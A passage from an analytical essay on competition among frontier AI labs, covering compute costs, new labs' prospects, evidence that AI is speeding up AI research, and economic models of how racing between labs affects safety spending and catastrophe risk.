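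Renting compute may also become harder. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two had 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and growth that fast may not last.

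An entrant could also find a partner, preferably one that doesn't sell a competing model. Teece warns that a partner with a scarce asset may copy the invention and become a stronger competitor than the inventor. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has less reason to copy a newcomer's idea than a cloud company with its own frontier model. It also benefits from helping newcomers, because more developers means more buyers for its chips. But it sells to the incumbents too, so working with Nvidia would give a newcomer good chips, but not better ones than its competitors can buy.

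The last step, that incumbents will copy the method first, depends on when they find out about it. OpenAI alerted DeepSeek by releasing o1. An entrant could instead keep its method and model private until it had enough compute, but in the meantime it would have to rely on investors' money, keep its researchers, and hope that nobody else had the same idea.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got in

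In 2017 Google had the transformer, enormous data centres and billions of users. OpenAI, a two-year-old research organisation with none of these, got further with Google's idea. Few people were sure then that making transformers much larger would work, and trying it was fairly cheap. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about half a million dollars on H100s today. This fits Teece's account of an industry's early years, when an inventor can do without most complementary assets.

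It isn't clear why Google moved slowly. The replacement effect may have played a part, since a chatbot that answered questions directly could have taken business from Google's search advertising. But Google's assets gave it time to recover, and several years after falling behind, it was again among the three firms that set capability records.

The transformer's inventors didn't automatically benefit from it either. Aidan Gomez, one of the original paper's eight authors, co-founded Cohere in 2019. Cohere built a business selling models to companies, but OpenAI, which invented neither the transformer nor the attention mechanism at its centre, became much larger.

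Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI. They already knew how to train large models and shared OpenAI's belief in scaling, so they didn't need a new algorithm. They later concentrated on programming, which became one of AI's most valuable uses. xAI entered in 2023, when scaling was no longer a secret, and got into the top three mostly by spending heavily on computers. It has since fallen behind. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Memphis data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

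These cases show that newcomers can reach the frontier, but none of them did it with an important algorithm that incumbents lacked. OpenAI took a published idea further than its inventor had, Anthropic's founders brought experience with them, and xAI spent heavily to catch up.

The conditions that helped earlier entrants have partly disappeared. Incumbents may still neglect a promising idea, and small experiments can still reveal some good ones. But using such an idea to compete at the frontier now costs much more than it did. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at about 90 times its rate in 2023, the year it released Claude.

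Suitable partners are also scarcer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google began investing billions in Anthropic in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of data centres but no leading model, so they had good reason to back an independent developer. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, observes that most large cloud companies have now partnered with a lab. It also finds that Nvidia has become the most active strategic investor in model developers, so some potential partners remain.

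### The new labs

Since 2024, well-known researchers have founded new labs, several of which are trying methods that the leaders have supposedly neglected. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked at six of the new labs. It counts a lab as having a frontier model if the lab has one of the top five models on a recognised index, or if reporting and independent experts establish that an unreleased model is equally good. The bracketed ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so "never" means at least a 10% chance that the lab doesn't reach the frontier.

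| Lab and best-known founder | Approach | Money raised | Forecast compute, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Forecast date of first frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | Undisclosed research, no products | about $8 billion | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | Open-weight models | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
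| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | Models that customers can adapt | over $2 billion | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | Automated research | first round still open | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
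| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models, which predict how an environment will change | about $1 billion | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

For comparison, OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the gap in computing capacity is smaller than the gap in power, but OpenAI's capacity will also have grown a lot by 2028.

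Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the earliest median date and the least public evidence. In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply it with new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Nvidia made the decision after rare access to SSI's research. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." He has a stake in people believing that, as Nvidia now does, but the deal suggests that a technically competent outsider found the research promising. Sutskever also said that the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to a Chinese report on the deal (卜, *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*).

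Estimates of how much SSI has raised range from about $8 billion to $12 billion. FutureSearch adds a reported $5 billion from Nvidia to about $3 billion from earlier rounds, while 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's money, from the data company PitchBook. Even $8 billion is about $160 million for each of SSI's roughly 50 employees. SSI can therefore rent a lot of compute without selling anything, which makes it the best test of whether secrecy can give an entrant time to build.

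Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters and ranked 13th of about a hundred models on Artificial Analysis's index. Willison quotes the company acknowledging that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. The company wants customers to adapt Inkling using Tinker, a training service it sells. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is already training more powerful successors.

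Thinking Machines may eventually have much more compute. Nvidia has invested in the company, and the two plan to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. By Nesov's figures, a gigawatt costs $45 billion. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have raised only $8.8 billion by the end of 2028, with a range of $2 billion to $25 billion, so someone else would have to buy most of the hardware and rent it out. FutureSearch's median estimate of the company's compute then is slightly under one gigawatt, and its low estimate is less than a sixth of a gigawatt.

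When Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, it said it had built a training system "once thought possible only inside the world's top labs", Dataconomy reported. A year later it released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Training a model that large is an achievement for a company founded in 2024, but Beam was far from the frontier. In its comparison of the six labs, FutureSearch lists Beam at 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, where fifth place scored 54. FutureSearch's page on Reflection instead lists a score of 18 and ranks Beam 11th of 12 open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Reflection is training a larger model. Reflection's rent for the SpaceX chips alone is $1.8 billion a year, so without other income, all the money it has ever raised would cover about two and a half years of rent.

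The other three are harder to judge by these measures. Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI. If either is right, his lab's progress may not show up on a language-model index for years. Discovery Loop, which Dean left Google to start in August 2026 with Google as an investor, may rely on other firms' frontier models and never need to train its own.

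FutureSearch concludes that the new labs have little chance of being competitive, mainly because it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first. It helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, so its view of the labs depends partly on a separate, much disputed forecast.

FutureSearch's forecasts imply that some newcomer is a good deal more likely to reach the frontier than any particular one is. They give five of the six labs at least a 10% chance each of having a frontier model by August 2029. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one lab had succeeded by then would be 41% or more. The combined probability is lower than that calculation suggests because a slowdown in today's methods would help several of the labs at once.

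Radical Ventures, an investor, makes a stronger case that a new team can reach the frontier. It cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof, and counts more than 40 new labs that raised $40 billion in three years. It owns stakes in Cohere, World Labs and many other developers, so it benefits if others agree. It also chose two teams that succeeded, and a fair test would include every team that tried.

The $40 billion doesn't show that investors expect most of these labs to succeed. Radical Ventures itself says that most won't reach the frontier, but that one success could pay for all the failures. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025. If a successful SSI would be worth $500 billion, a 6% chance of success justifies that price, before accounting for the wait for a return and dilution from new shares.

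The sums are also small by the leaders' standards. According to Radical Ventures, the new labs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion between them. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than five months. Radical Ventures thinks that guaranteed access to compute now limits a new lab more than money does.

### Buying the company or hiring its people

If an entrant can't afford to exploit its idea, an incumbent may buy the company. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggested in 2025 that promising start-ups without enough resources could end up inside the technology giants their founders had left. This can be a reasonable outcome for an investor, and Radical Ventures treats it as the usual one for a new lab. A good idea can therefore reach the frontier without increasing the number of firms there.

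AI incumbents have often hired a start-up's founders and staff without buying the company. In March 2024, the start-up Inflection announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection survived but stopped trying to compete at the frontier. In August 2024, Google reached a similar deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, returned to Google as part of the deal and became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

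Incumbents can also recruit a few important people without any deal. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy SSI and, after Sutskever refused, set out to hire SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Gross left SSI that month. Meta hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, in October 2025, and OpenAI rehired two other Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, in January 2026.

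This weakens an entrant's position when it tries to sell. In the earlier patent race, the newcomer could collect most of the value of its discovery because the incumbent had to buy the patent. Without a patent, an incumbent can hire the entrant's researchers instead. If ten researchers understand a new method, hiring all of them at $100 million each would cost $1 billion, about 3% of what investors thought SSI was worth, and the incumbent may not need all ten.

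Researchers also leave frontier labs to start new ones. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of the new labs who came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs it tracks combined. Some of them bring the practical knowledge that helped Anthropic start. But Google has invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop and supplies cloud computing to both, so it could profit from their discoveries even if its former employees never come back.

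## What changes if AI systems do the inventing?

Firms compete hard for researchers because people have made most of AI's discoveries so far. AI systems now do a growing share of that work at the leading labs. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up research, and the research yields algorithms that make the next model better. If the loop is strong enough, a firm slightly ahead could pull away without hiring anyone or buying more chips.

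The usual measure of the loop's strength is the returns to software research, r, where "software" covers algorithms and data. Epoch AI defines r as the number of times training efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

### When does progress feed on itself?

Suppose the field has done 100 units of research so far, and AI systems then take over all of the research. They start at 100 units a year on a fixed stock of chips, and their research speed doubles each time efficiency doubles.

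| Returns to research (r) | First doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

When r is 2, efficiency doubles once total research reaches 141 units, which takes five months. The next doubling needs 59 more units, but the systems now do 200 a year, so it comes sooner. When r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, but the systems only work twice as fast after each one, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress therefore slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1, at least until something other than research effort holds it back.

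Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. According to Davidson, a common way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Assuming those inputs grow fourfold a year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7. But Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain, 2× to 50×, gives an r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.8.

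Published estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, which makes r too low if the true rate is closer to tenfold. Others may be too high, because part of the measured gain came from using scale-dependent algorithms in ever larger training runs, and that part would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Davidson thinks this second error is small. In his hypothetical example, where the yearly gain is 3.3-fold or 2.5-fold depending on the scale, correcting it would lower r by about a quarter. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, worries more about compute and leans against a runaway acceleration, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year if AI takes over AI research.

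The calculation above also assumed that more efficient algorithms automatically make AI systems better researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats that as a separate step and estimates that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point would raise research productivity 3.3-fold annually, while 15% would raise it sevenfold. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it has been getting stronger.

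Coordination could be another limit. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers might make limited progress, because somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results.

### What the leading labs report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind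 of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

Anthropic's own model therefore did the grading. The share of work Claude does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

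OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day a human researcher works (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The company also says it has built an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks of up to a few days (OpenAI, 2026, *Research acceleration*). People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

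Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if AI's help has only made up for discoveries becoming harder to find.

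### METR's look inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

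The twofold figure is very uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could copy some of what makes its research faster.

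Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have increased the company's research labour about tenfold. Training compute also contributes to progress, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

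That result depends heavily on the assumed importance of experiments. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in an earlier example, labour has to rise 8 to 27 times, the cube of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost, which fits Cotra's estimate. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) judged such answers weak evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

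### Are the models good researchers?

On November 20, METR published tests of public models, which any firm can rent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

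The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is difficult when the task is to choose a worthwhile research direction.

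*TasteVal* tests a skill between those two, choosing experiments for a given problem. The model describes each experiment and a fixed coding agent runs it on a single H100, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. The benchmark has eight problems, on subjects such as selecting training data, and allows 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, and the benchmark compares the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

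Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came first among 20 models and was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Frontier models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time used, has doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating.

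The benchmark's makers classified 540 model submissions and found no newly invented component in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test may leave too little room for invention. The test also gives the researcher a clear score to improve, which frontier research often lacks. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

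These results suggest that AI already speeds up the search for improvements to known methods. There is much less evidence that it can invent a new method as important as the transformer. This favours incumbents, because they have more existing systems to tune and, with more customers, earn more from each small gain.

### Private models and bought researchers

A firm can use a new model for research before outsiders get access to it. Anthropic's staff had the restricted Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability. Charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included more unreleased models, spanning three generations according to 机器之心's headline.

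Outsiders can also miss a change of pace when firms keep models private. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Automation also lets a firm increase its research labour by using more compute. Talented researchers are scarce, and ten of them don't work ten times as fast as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it added. But a firm with enough chips can run as many copies of its best model as it likes.

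Automating research could hurt entrants whose main strength is their staff. Suppose an incumbent has ten times an entrant's compute but only twice as many researchers, all equally good. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and σ is 1, the incumbent's research effort is 5.8 times the entrant's. If AI agents then replace the researchers, and each firm runs agents in proportion to its compute, the ratio rises to ten. Safe Superintelligence, which has roughly 50 employees, would have reason to worry about this. Automation would help an entrant that was further behind in researchers than in compute. If the incumbent had 20 times as many researchers and still had ten times the compute, automation would reduce its advantage from 12.6 times to ten.

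### What entrants can rent

Opus 5.5, the best experimenter in *TasteVal*, is on public sale, so new firms can use it too. An average run with it cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. A start-up with $1 million could pay for about 3,500 runs with Opus 5.5 or 110 with human experts. With Opus 5.5, it could explore many more ideas than a team of its size could before, and it wouldn't have to outbid OpenAI for staff.

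Cheap AI labour doesn't lower the computing cost of large experiments, though. The chip accounted for at most $100 of that $282, but a test of 10^22 operations still costs at least $14,000, whether a person or a model designs it. The entrant's lack of compute therefore matters more as AI labour gets cheaper.

Entrants also depend on their rivals for these models. They pay the retail price, while Anthropic pays only what it costs to run Claude. The seller also decides when to release a model and what customers can use it for. For example, both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of *TasteVal*'s eight problems. Competition limits this power as long as several firms sell good models, because an entrant can switch suppliers or run an open-weight model itself.

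### When would a short lead become a lasting one?

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. It measures progress in "ordinary months", meaning the amount a firm achieved in a month before AI began to help. A leader starts four ordinary months ahead of a rival and finishes a new model every six months. It uses each model privately for a while, and during that time it advances faster than the rival, which has only older public models. The firms otherwise advance at the same speed, except that the rival gains three ordinary months in each cycle by copying. The lead then changes in each cycle by:

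(leader's pace − rival's pace) × months of private access − 3

| Leader's pace during private access | Rival's pace | Private access needed to keep the lead | Lead after two years with four months of private access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 12 months (longer than the cycle) | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 months | none |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 months | 8 ordinary months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 months | 16 ordinary months |

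The leader's advantage depends on how much better its private model is than the models its rival can rent. Suppose the leader moves at twice the ordinary pace, as METR estimates Anthropic does, and has private access for three and a half months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The lead then shrinks by 1.25 ordinary months per cycle if public models let the rival move at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, but grows by half an ordinary month per cycle if they don't help the rival at all.

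The rival's ability to copy matters just as much. A leader that kept its models private for longer would give rivals less to study and distil. If copying then let the rival recover only one ordinary month per cycle, the leader in the second row would need only two months of private access to keep its lead. If r is above 1, the leader's pace could also rise from one cycle to the next, so a lead that started to grow would grow faster each cycle.

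The lag between public models could hide such a change. If every firm progresses twice as fast and a rival stays four calendar months behind, it is behind by eight months of progress at the old pace instead of four.

A leading firm that keeps its best model private also risks losing customers to its rivals, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are so closely matched. That gives each of them a reason to release early, unless it is far enough ahead that even its second-best model outsells everyone else's.

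## Do more rivals mean faster racing and less spending on safety?

A firm that rushes out an AI model to keep its customers has less time to make it safe. Most models of research races leave this out. The firms in Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, for example, can waste money on research but can't cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) adds the possibility of disaster to a model of a race.

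Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

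Suppose everyone can see that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team has to lower its own to s − Δ to win, and that is then its probability of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains by undercutting the leader only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ exceeds e. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader builds an AI with an 80% chance of disaster.

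The table applies the formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the three-team risks to 0%, 25% and 32%. Extra teams raise the risk partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 10 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five.

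The teams choose their safety level once, and a single winner ends the contest, whereas AI firms make such choices repeatedly and none has won for good. Some experiments also let players choose repeatedly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players run rival companies for at least five rounds, and nine on average. A safe step costs money and moves a company forward by 1. An unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 but increases the chance that it loses everything at the end.

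In a similar experiment with people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind took more unsafe steps. That result came from an analysis the experimenters hadn't planned, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, it suggests that a trailing lab may be as worrying as one with a narrow lead.

### What a month's delay is worth

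In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between labs during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety, a fixed share of its choosing for capabilities research, and the rest to serve customers. Slower capabilities research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the catastrophe hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, so delay doesn't necessarily reduce the risk.

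The labs compete for a commercial prize in what economists call a logit contest. If lab n finishes the period at month T_n, its chance of winning is:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (sum of e^(−κT_m) over all labs)

Here κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a lab a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win. Against two rivals that are both a year behind, it would win 55% of the time. Each lab also has a business that keeps its value whoever wins the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys everything all the labs own.

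Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab lowers the catastrophe hazard added up over the whole period. If only one of N labs waits, the total falls by V/N. The waiting lab loses r, the monthly interest rate, because its rewards come later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning get worse, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

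V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that slows every lab equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged and includes the whole benefit of delay, so its hurdle is just r. With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the racing hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, a month's delay that just met the racing hurdle would lower it to about 73%, and racing labs would reject any delay that achieved less.

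| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rows for four and five labs exaggerate how hard labs would race. Labs that used 95% of their compute for research and 5% for safety would have none left to serve customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' rewards, but a real lab needs that revenue to pay for its computers.

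The common rule is also extreme, because it nearly stops capability research, and the labs finish only because their compute keeps doubling every six months. A rule that delays the finish by at most a year can lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47%. Finishing about three years later than the racing labs would lower it to 12%, so most of the benefit requires more than a year of delay but not the full 51 months.

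Requiring safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if labs' speed isn't also limited. If each of the three labs has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they all put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they also followed a common rule on research, it would fall to 4.1%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed the 75% probability of catastrophe, taking it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race at that speed despite that much danger, but it can't show that the prize makes labs race.

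If the assumed probability of catastrophe is 25%, the racing hurdle that fits is 1.7% a month, still nearly seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule would then lower that probability from 25% to 3.8%. If the assumed probability is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure than these general forecasts because it assumes a takeoff at full speed.

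Another assumption affects what happens when a lab enters. In the baseline, the total catastrophe hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. Each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it as others join, so each has less reason to slow down. Gan also considers a version in which every lab keeps the same catastrophe hazard of its own, however many rivals it has. With three labs as the reference point, the hurdle becomes:

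V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

With the baseline numbers, this gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each now has slightly less reason to race, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises with every lab Gan adds, up to five, because each brings its own danger. This version seems closer to what would happen if a new company trained its own frontier model. I put more weight on the result that extra labs add to total danger than on the claim that they make every lab race harder.

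In both versions, a new lab enters with as much compute as the others have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers a fixed pool of resources that more firms have to share. Splitting the pool moves resources from safety to speed, so the breakthrough comes sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

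The two models also differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, when one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even speed up in response to one lab's modest slowdown.

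### When rivals can hold each other back

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without such an agreement.

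Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, somewhere in between. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the catastrophe hazard from racing, expressed as one constant rate. The outcome depends on which of these ranges λ falls in:

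| Catastrophe hazard from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not constant racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would generally be better off if neither moved faster than safety research, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because each firm has more to lose from a disaster. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

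Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's new capability only after a delay, L, the rival can race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the firm responds. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the interest rate is again 3 and the catastrophe hazard again stays constant once capability passes safety, the longest delay that sustains restraint is 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. These delays are in the model's own units of time and don't translate into months, but they show that firms have to discover each other's progress sooner when the race seems less dangerous.

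This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information made the race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once. A leader that sees a close rival takes more risk, and neither team can reward the other for being careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so each knows that if it races, its rival will too.

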